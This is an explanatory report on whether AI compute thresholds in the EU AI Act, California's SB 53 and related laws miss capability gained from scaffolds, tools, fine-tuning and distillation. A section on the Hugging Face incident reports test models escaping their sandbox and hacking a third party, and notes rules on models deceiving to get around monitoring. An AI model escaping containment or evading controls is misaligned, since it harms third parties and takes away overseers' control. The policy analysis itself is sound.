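# Whether AI capability thresholds can survive scaffolding and add-ons that evade their definitions

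## What do AI thresholds measure, and what is an add-on?

An AI capability threshold is a level set in a law or company policy above which extra duties apply to a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting it to a regulator. Ability is hard to measure, so most legal thresholds count something that goes into making the model, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations.

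A finished model can gain new abilities when people give it tools, memory, more time to work or some further training on special data, while its measured training compute stays the same or barely rises. American gun law has a similar problem with accessories that give a legal rifle much of the effect of a restricted weapon without bringing it under the statutory definition.

### Counting the operations

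A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Engineers measure the amount of computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares compute to the distance a car has travelled.

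For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. About two are used when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat under the EU's threshold.

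Running a finished model needs only the first two operations, so this one uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. This is called inference compute. An agent that gets through a million tokens on a hard task uses roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about one thirty-millionth of what training took. All the model's users together would have to run 30 trillion tokens through it before inference had used as much compute as training. If a law added the inference compute of one long job to the training total, the total would barely change.

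Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s would train the example model in a little over 17 days. Erben, Negele and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the factor of ten between one legal threshold and the next.

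Parameter count alone is a weaker measure, though President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, included "at least tens of billions of parameters" in one of its definitions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that some designs multiply the parameters without adding much capability, because the model uses only a fraction of them on any one token. Developers can also prune parameters from a finished model with little loss in performance. Parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of training data either. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens takes ten times the compute but leaves the parameter count unchanged.

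People disagree about which training compute to count. Published estimates usually cover only pre-training, the long first stage on broad data. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pre-training too. They argued that the research linking compute to performance dealt with pre-training, and that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically added only about 1 percent. Downstream firms also fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring every version again would burden everyone involved. A recital to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) observes that Executive Order 14110 did not specify which training to count. The share of compute used after pre-training can also be much higher than 1 percent. Erben and colleagues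 estimate that it was about 20 percent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler's paper remains the fullest statement of the original case for compute thresholds. The case rests on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. All three relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

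The case for compute thresholds rested mostly on convenience. Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to work it out before committing millions of dollars of chip time. The calculation itself costs almost nothing, and a cloud company can confirm how much hardware a customer used without seeing the model's design. Using more compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts students and small firms. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. Ability tests compared badly. They can't be run until a model exists, their results shift with small changes in wording, and failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. LawAI's article largely agreed, and called compute thresholds one of the best options then available.

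Developers can easily calculate the figures they report, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American, EU and British arrangements all rely on these self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

Heim and Koessler also thought the measure hard to evade, because a developer who uses less training compute with the same algorithms gets a worse model. They accepted that later enhancements could help a lot, but doubted that these would let a model skip several generations of scaling. They wrote this in 2024, shortly before OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed, which improve their answers by working through long chains of intermediate steps. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, and that their recommendations would probably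 have been different a year earlier. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, saying that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. That may be right, but a threshold only needs compute to sort models well enough for its purpose.

Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look. Tests of ability would then determine which precautions the developer must take. They compare this to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a thorough study only if it does. A threshold used on its own to decide whether a model is dangerous would have to be far more accurate than an initial filter.

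False alarms are tolerable in a filter. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time and money on tests, and the regulator can lift the remaining duties. Misses are worse, because a model below the threshold never gets the tests that would have exposed the mistake. Add-ons mainly cause misses. Defending compute as "only a filter" therefore answers the objection that the threshold includes harmless models, but is a much weaker answer to the objection that it leaves out capable ones.

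### The kinds of add-on

An add-on is anything someone adds to a finished model to make it more capable. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the resulting gains by source: more inference compute, a better system around the model, or assets the developer never had.

More inference compute means letting the model reason for longer, or having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. A scaffold is software around the model that feeds its output back to it, stores notes between steps, divides up the work or calls other models. Tools let the model act on something outside itself, for instance by searching the web or running code. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw in software.

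Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose changes the model's parameters, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Specialist data can be used in fine-tuning or made available to the model while it works. Developers can't get some of this data, such as classified files or a laboratory's unpublished results, so they can't test what the model will do with it.

Distillation is slightly different because it produces a new model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one and has its own, often much smaller, compute count. It belongs here because the new model gains ability from the stronger one, but its count leaves out most of the compute used to train that stronger model.

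In practice, builders combine these. Goemans and colleagues describe a hacking agent whose skill comes partly from software that finds weaknesses and partly from the inference compute that lets it test many of them. They also note that a scaffold costs little compared with pre-training, and that anyone can copy it once they know how to build it.

Most scaffolding and add-ons fall outside what the law calls a model. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the parameters and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, but concede that there is no agreed boundary. The EU's systemic-risk rules apply to models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the training-compute cutoff may miss the real source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators stretch the meaning of computation used for training "quite far".

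### Structural and functional definitions

A compute threshold is a structural definition because it classifies a model by how it was built. A functional definition classifies a model by what it does or can do. Executive Order 14110 used both. Its provisional test for general-purpose models relied only on a compute figure. Its broader definition was mainly functional and included models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that "could easily" be modified to do so. The modification wording could cover add-ons that a compute figure would miss, but it leaves developers unsure how easy the modification must be.

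LawAI's companion paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, describes the trade-off between defining frontier models by compute and defining them by ability. Compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and definitions that stack proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Defining the category by ability removes one proxy but gives up the certainty of a number that the developer can know in advance. A May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 combined the two approaches. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to be as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Later amendments dropped the second part, and the governor vetoed the bill.

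### Evasion and ageing

A capable model can end up below a threshold through evasion or threshold ageing. Evasion means arranging a product so that it stays outside a rule while doing what the rule was meant to cover. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to evade compute thresholds, including building on parts of existing models and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Threshold ageing happens without any such plan, as progress in the field reduces the compute needed to produce the same ability.

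Compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. LawAI's first article cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget would. At that pace, the compute needed for a given model halves four times in three years, so a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^23. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress and distinguish it from circumvention, which seems right.

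A threshold can also become too broad as technology improves. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were, in LawAI's words, "ineffective at best". Cheaper chips could similarly bring ever smaller developers over a compute threshold, even as better algorithms let capable models stay below it.

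Ageing and evasion need different remedies. A regulator can address ageing by revising the number on a schedule, provided it picks the right direction. Revision does little against evasion, since a firm that has designed its product around one number can design around the next. To address evasion, the regulator has to change what it counts or who carries the duty. Erben and colleagues warn that even this creates new incentives, because firms benefit from designs that only formally comply with each definition of what counts. It may be impossible to tell ageing from evasion in a single case. A firm that trains a smaller model and runs it for longer may be evading the rule, or it may have found that this is cheaper.

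### Four test cases

Where possible, the cases below use the example model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds the scaffold. The cases differ largely in who fills which role.

1. A firm wraps a below-threshold model in agent software and runs it for a long time. It supplies tools, memory and a large inference budget, and leaves the parameters alone. The training compute remains exactly 6 × 10^24 FLOP however well the agent performs. There is an identifiable company, which may or may not have trained the model.

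2. Several firms in turn fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Each starts from the previous firm's version and adds a small amount. If ten firms each add 1 percent of the original compute, the total comes to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a regulator who traced the whole chain would find it under the line, and each firm can truthfully say that it changed very little.

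3. A developer distils a covered model into a smaller one. Suppose the small model has 10 billion parameters and learns from a trillion tokens that the large one wrote. Its own training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's figure. Whether any of the large model's compute belongs in the sum depends on the accounting rule. Erben and colleagues would leave out the cost of generating text that other training runs could reuse, though they acknowledge that the EU's recital lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

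4. A user privately combines an open-weight model, tools and specialist data, with no provider involved. Everything runs on the user's own hardware, and the user sells nothing and publishes nothing. One person is deployer, user and scaffold-builder at once. The original developer released the parameters some time ago and has no way of knowing that the combination exists.

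## Which models do the current laws cover, and which have they missed?

The example model in the four test cases took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so it falls below every compute threshold now in force. The European Union's threshold is the lowest, at 10^25. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all use 10^26. The table also includes the lapsed federal order that first used 10^26 and two proposals that Congress hasn't passed.

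| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the number, and how fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The broader definition also asked for tens of billions of parameters | The Secretary of Commerce could, at any time and without Congress |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk | The European Commission. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time |
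| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The Legislature. A change usually takes effect the next January, or sooner with a two-thirds vote |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Follows California's wording | The Legislature, on no fixed timetable |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Follows California's wording | The General Assembly. A bill passed after May waits until the following June unless three-fifths of each house vote otherwise |
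| Great American AI Act (draft in the US House) | 10^26 | Follows California's wording | Not law; the sponsors can still rewrite it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 | Aimed at large developers | Not law; Congress would have to adopt it first |

None of these numbers marks a point at which models become dangerous. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, finds no strong technical basis for them. When the Biden administration chose 10^26, no model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to pass it, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so no released model crossed its main threshold while it was in force.

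### Who can move the threshold

The executive order had the most flexible arrangement in the table. Its 10^26 figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was then supposed to keep updating. But the scheme was also easy to abolish, and a new president did so with a signature.

The EU has a firmer legal basis for updating its threshold. The AI Act sets its capability standard by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model meets that standard. A developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can amend the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The figure was still 10^25 in August 2026, when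 the Center for Data Innovation described these powers.

The rebuttal can only exempt models, such as a large one that turns out to be unremarkable. The Commission has to designate a small but very capable model individually, because it never triggers the presumption.

California has twice considered letting officials reset the threshold in its AI legislation, but neither proposal became law. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency reset it from 2027. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a version of SB 53 that let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, to keep the bill responsive to new technology. The version that the Assembly analysed in September no longer included that power. It instead had the Department of Technology advise lawmakers on the law's scope, starting in 2027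 according to a California Legislature analysis.

It is reasonable to keep the decision with legislators, because developers plan training runs months ahead and benefit from a stable threshold, and because people elect legislatures to make decisions such as which companies carry legal duties. But legislation is slow. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so anything faster needs a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause or another route, such as an executive order. If the Department recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature passed it that year, it would apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every nine months, as estimated earlier, a threshold that was right in January 2027 would be about 2.5 times too high when it took effect.

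Congress may be no quicker. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three competing federal bills. The act is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, long enough for two halvings. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so the 10^26 figure in California, New York and Illinois could remain in use alongside a new federal regime.

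The revenue condition in SB 53 narrows the law further. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year only has to publish a higher-level summary of its transparency report, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Developers above the compute threshold must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, whatever their revenue. A company that has never trained a model above that threshold has no duties under the Act, even if it earns billions.

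Lawmakers foresaw part of this. The opening findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) accept that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The findings do not mention large companies releasing frontier models that fall below the threshold.

### Claude models under 10^26

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for scaling its models safely, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. Some took far fewer. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarized his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

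*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes the stages after pre-training, among them reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The figure therefore can't be explained away as a count of pre-training alone.

McCandlish did not say which models he meant, how many there were, or how much compute they had used. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, pointed out that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. He guessed that several versions of Opus, a smaller Claude model, were below it. Before the disclosure, he had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 operations. If his new guess is right, a careful outsider's estimate was at least three times the true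 figure. That error is much larger than the average 1.4-fold difference between the two methods of estimating compute that Erben, Negele and colleagues compared, and it is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the American threshold.

He also did not give the number format the chips used for arithmetic. The state laws count every integer or floating-point operation as one, whatever its precision, but chips perform low-precision operations faster, typically at twice the rate and on Nvidia's newest design at more than four times the rate. Two training runs that use the same chips for the same number of days can therefore differ severalfold in the amount of compute counted under the laws. Nesov suspects that part of his error came from assuming a lower precision than Anthropic used.

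SB 53 attaches some duties to the developer and others to each model. If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer, and given its revenue it must publish a safety framework. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not one, however capable it is. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but the public is then relying on a company policy that Anthropic can change.

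Some of these models probably fall within the EU's rules. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more Claude models, which implies that some are between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

McCandlish attributes much of frontier models' recent gain in ability to better algorithms rather than more compute, which would explain why they need so little of it. If that is right, this is a fairly pure case of threshold ageing, since nobody had to design a model to avoid the law. A company that wanted to exploit the gap would also have had little reason to announce it and ask for a threshold ten times lower.

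The size of the shift is about what one would expect. The Biden administration chose the 10^26 figure in October 2023, 38 months before McCandlish's statement. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 19 in that time. What took 10^26 operations with 2023 methods would now take about 5 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's threshold. The nine-month figure is only an estimate, and it describes a trend across the field rather than Anthropic's own progress. But even at half that rate, 10^26 operations would now provide more than four times as much effective training as they did in October 2023.

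Nesov, an outsider, speculates that one Opus model may have learned partly from the larger Mythos through distillation. If so, some of the Opus model's ability came from compute not included in its own count, and algorithms explain less of that ability than they seem to. This can't be tested from McCandlish's statement.

He also expects compute thresholds to become outdated faster. As AI does more of the research into algorithms, capabilities could rise faster even if training runs hardly grow. If he is right, the nine-month halving time is an optimistic assumption for scheduling revisions, and an annual review would lag even further behind the technology. He still regards compute as an important basis of AI development, but thinks regulation should also take account of what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

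Nesov supposes that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that training methods which became available in 2026 give roughly a threefold saving. A developer using them could then build a model as strong as Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, right at the American threshold, and any further saving would put the model below it. Nesov was replying to backslashN's worry that international agreements based on monitoring compute had become unworkable. He offered the estimate as reassurance, because such a model would still need a very large training run, but it is less reassuring for a statute with a fixed threshold.

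Developers have begun to discuss other measures. On the day of McCandlish's statement, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss. Unlike a compute count, loss improves when algorithms improve, so a limit based on it would not become outdated in the same way. Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore miss whatever that stage adds, as well as anything added later by tools and agent software.

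### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that no California disclosure rule applied. OpenAI revealed the incident voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days later, and SB 53 didn't apply to those either.

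Either the two models had used too little compute to count as frontier models, or the incident had done too little harm to be reportable, or both. The two problems have different remedies.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. But he also said Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, and the large labs generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. So it is unclear how he would know how much compute OpenAI's two models had used.

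The evidence for the harm requirement is better. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That wording fits the seriousness of an incident more naturally than the size of a model. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises as injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage. A developer has to report harm on that scale, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a theft of model weights with the same result. A break-in at a hosting company that hurts nobody falls well short of all of these.

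SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that cause no harm. They must report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape from a sandbox could arguably qualify, depending on whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely found a way out, and on how much the episode added to the risk of a catastrophe. The state evidently wasn't persuaded that it qualified.

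OpenAI's request for amendments also suggests that the compute threshold was not the problem. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face hack and requires no minimum number of injuries. The request would leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged, so if OpenAI's models had been below it, the amendment would not have covered the incident that prompted it. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI may have had its own reasons for drafting the request narrowly.

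So the harm requirement alone was probably enough to exempt the incident from reporting. The compute threshold may have exempted it too, but outsiders don't know how much compute was used for the model. This matters for Anthropic's proposal because, if California lowered the threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, a developer could have the same accident and still have no duty to report it.

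State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the governor should have accepted the earlier bill. He has a fair argument. Both bills started from the same compute threshold of 10^26, but they differed in which incidents developers had to report. SB 1047 covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, even if no harm had occurred yet.

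The state's official response came in November. Newsom had convened a panel of experts after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). California's Government Operations Agency consulted the panel and produced a report called "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The official summary, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), contains no finding on whether compute or harm kept the Hugging Face incident outside SB 53, and no new compute figure.

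The report contains proposals that would address either cause. The state would widen incident reporting, which addresses the harm requirement. Independent testing would cover every stage of training, development and deployment, so people outside the company could examine a model before it reached the public. The state would also set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that phrase would remove the compute threshold from the baseline duties and cover many firms that have never trained a large model. The Legislature would more likely have to draw a new line, but the summary does not specify where. The report also recommends powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

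These are recommendations, and SB 53 has not changed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature on them from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California also still has to decide which companies the policy should cover as it implements the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

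The Carnegie report describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. A gap in coverage is a particular problem for such a law because when an incident falls outside the reporting rules, legislators lose some of the information that would have shown them the rules were too narrow. They learned of this incident because OpenAI chose to tell them.

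### The complaint that thresholds catch too much

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold of 10^25 operations would reach startups. He has a point on cost alone, since Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of that size costs $7 million, which a startup with serious investors could easily afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at the same prices. Both costs fall as chips get cheaper.

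Anthropic's proposal mostly avoids this objection because it applies to large developers. If a law combined a 10^25 FLOP threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold, few startups would face the strictest duties. The objection is stronger against a threshold based only on compute, like the EU's. However, a young company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, and a revenue condition lightens its duties when it is likely to have the fewest safety staff.

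This argument is also partly about Anthropic's motives. Hashim and colleagues quote an open letter accusing the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The usual worry is that the lower threshold Anthropic proposed would burden its competitors. McCandlish says it would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models just under the current threshold. No one outside the labs can check this while the other developers keep their figures secret.

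The longer-term complaint is that the threshold will cover too many models. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, which cites the projection, argues that a line the Biden administration drew to capture a handful of systems will end up capturing a couple of hundred. Developers of harmless models would then have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports. Rules meant for exceptional models would also work less well once the models they cover are no longer exceptional.

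This deserves some weight, and more in America than in Europe. The EU's rebuttal procedure at least gives unremarkable models a way out, as Heim and Koessler's idea of an initial filter requires. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 can't escape the Act by showing that the model is mediocre. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report things, which is a fairly light burden for a company that could afford the training run. An earlier version of the bill was heavier. According to the September 2025 Assembly analysis, lawmakers dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold to meet opponents' concerns.

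Two hundred models could also come from fewer than two hundred companies, since one developer may release several versions a year, each counted separately. The number of firms with duties will grow more slowly than the number of models, and the revenue threshold limits how many firms have the strictest duties. A developer can also reuse most of its safety framework from one version to the next.

McCandlish's disclosure makes the projection less certain. Where developers keep their compute secret, counts of models above a threshold depend on outside estimates, and he says those estimates have been too high for Anthropic. If other developers have also become more efficient than observers assume, fewer models are above 10^26 today than the published counts suggest. Growth in spending could still produce hundreds by 2030. But a projection based on the growth of training runs will be wrong if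 developers increasingly get their gains from algorithms, as Anthropic describes.

Both complaints can be correct, because they assume different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to identify models with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve, since ever smaller training runs will produce that ability. One meant to single out the few most advanced models has to rise as the leading developers spend more, or it will cover ordinary products too. The Center for Data Innovation leans towards keeping the category small. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update it regularly. Such a definition could keep the category small only as long as few models have those abilities. Once many do, Congress would have to choose between covering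 them all and covering only the leaders.

Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would partly correct for its being three years out of date, and would cover at least some of the Claude models it now misses. It still wouldn't cover the four test cases, because the resulting model in each is also below 10^25. New York's law once covered some distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision when they brought the law into line with California's.

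## How much can tools, agent software and longer running times add to a finished model?

The gap in the thresholds matters only if add-ons make a real difference to what a model can do, and they often do. Published estimates range from no gain to the equivalent of a training run more than a hundred times larger, and the same add-on can produce either result depending on the task. The gains tend to be largest in mathematics, programming and hacking, because software can check the answers. Extra running time barely improves answers to medical questions.

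### How a fixed model improves

A model's parameters stay the same while it writes, so an add-on can help only by changing the text the model reads or by choosing among the texts it writes.

Tools change what the model reads. The scaffold lists the available commands in the model's instructions. When the model writes one of them, ordinary software pauses the model, runs the command and pastes the result into the text, and the model then continues. The model no longer has to do long multiplication or recall dates itself, and it can test a program by running it. The most common scaffold, ReAct, repeats this cycle until the model submits an answer.

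A scaffold can raise the chance of a correct answer by having a model attempt a problem many times. If the model solves the problem 5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^n, or 56 percent for 16 attempts and more than 99 percent for 100. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again. The scaffold also has to pick out the right answer. It can run tests on candidate programs, take a majority vote on questions with short answers, and use a second model, called a verifier, to rate the candidates for other questions.

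A model can also reason for longer before answering. Each step it writes becomes part of what it reads next, so it can split up a long calculation, notice a mistake and go back. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, and uses parallel scaling for making many separate attempts. The paper's theory reproduces a pattern that experimenters often see, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score.

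Long reasoning eventually fills the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Scaffolds make room by summarising or deleting older material. Even crude deletion can help a lot. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model of the same name, describes a web-research test in which the model overran the window on more than a fifth of the questions. It scored 51.4 percent without help, and 67.6 percent when the scaffold deleted the record of earlier tool calls each time the window was nearly full.

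Multi-agent scaffolds divide the work among several models, usually copies of the same one with different instructions. One might write a plan, others carry out its parts, and another review the results. Each then reads only what it needs. The reviewer helps because language models are generally better at judging a solution than at producing one.

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three sources of improvement: inference gain (more computation), systems gain (tools, scaffolds, prompts and narrow fine-tuning) and asset gain (resources the developer can't get). Inference and systems gains are hard to separate in practice, because a multi-agent scaffold usually uses more tokens too. Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from putting models in robots and from models that keep learning after release, though continued learning would mean the model's parameters were no longer fixed.

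### Converting gains into training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten more on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
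2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide: gain = C′ / C.

Suppose a model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. If a scaffold gives it a gain of 5 at finding software flaws, it performs that task like a plain model trained with 5 × 2 × 10^25 = 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold. The training compute that counts for legal purposes is still 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model from the test cases, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would need a gain of about 1.7 to perform like a model at the EU's threshold and about 17 for the American one.

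Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a verifier picked the best. This combination outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

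| Enhancement | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | 1 |
| LATS (an agent that explores several lines of action) | Short programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 |
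| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Mathematics word problems | More than 26 | 200 |
| AlphaCode with 1,000 times as many attempts | Programming contests | More than 100 | About 1,000 |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5. When an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

These figures are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, so asking for it is unlikely to produce another ninefold gain. Later work uses the unit less, partly because its third step has become harder. The size of C′ depends on the model family and training methods assumed, and both change quickly.

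The gains also depend on the task. A calculator doesn't help a model answer a history question, whereas extra training usually improves a model at almost everything. A gain of 5 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute.

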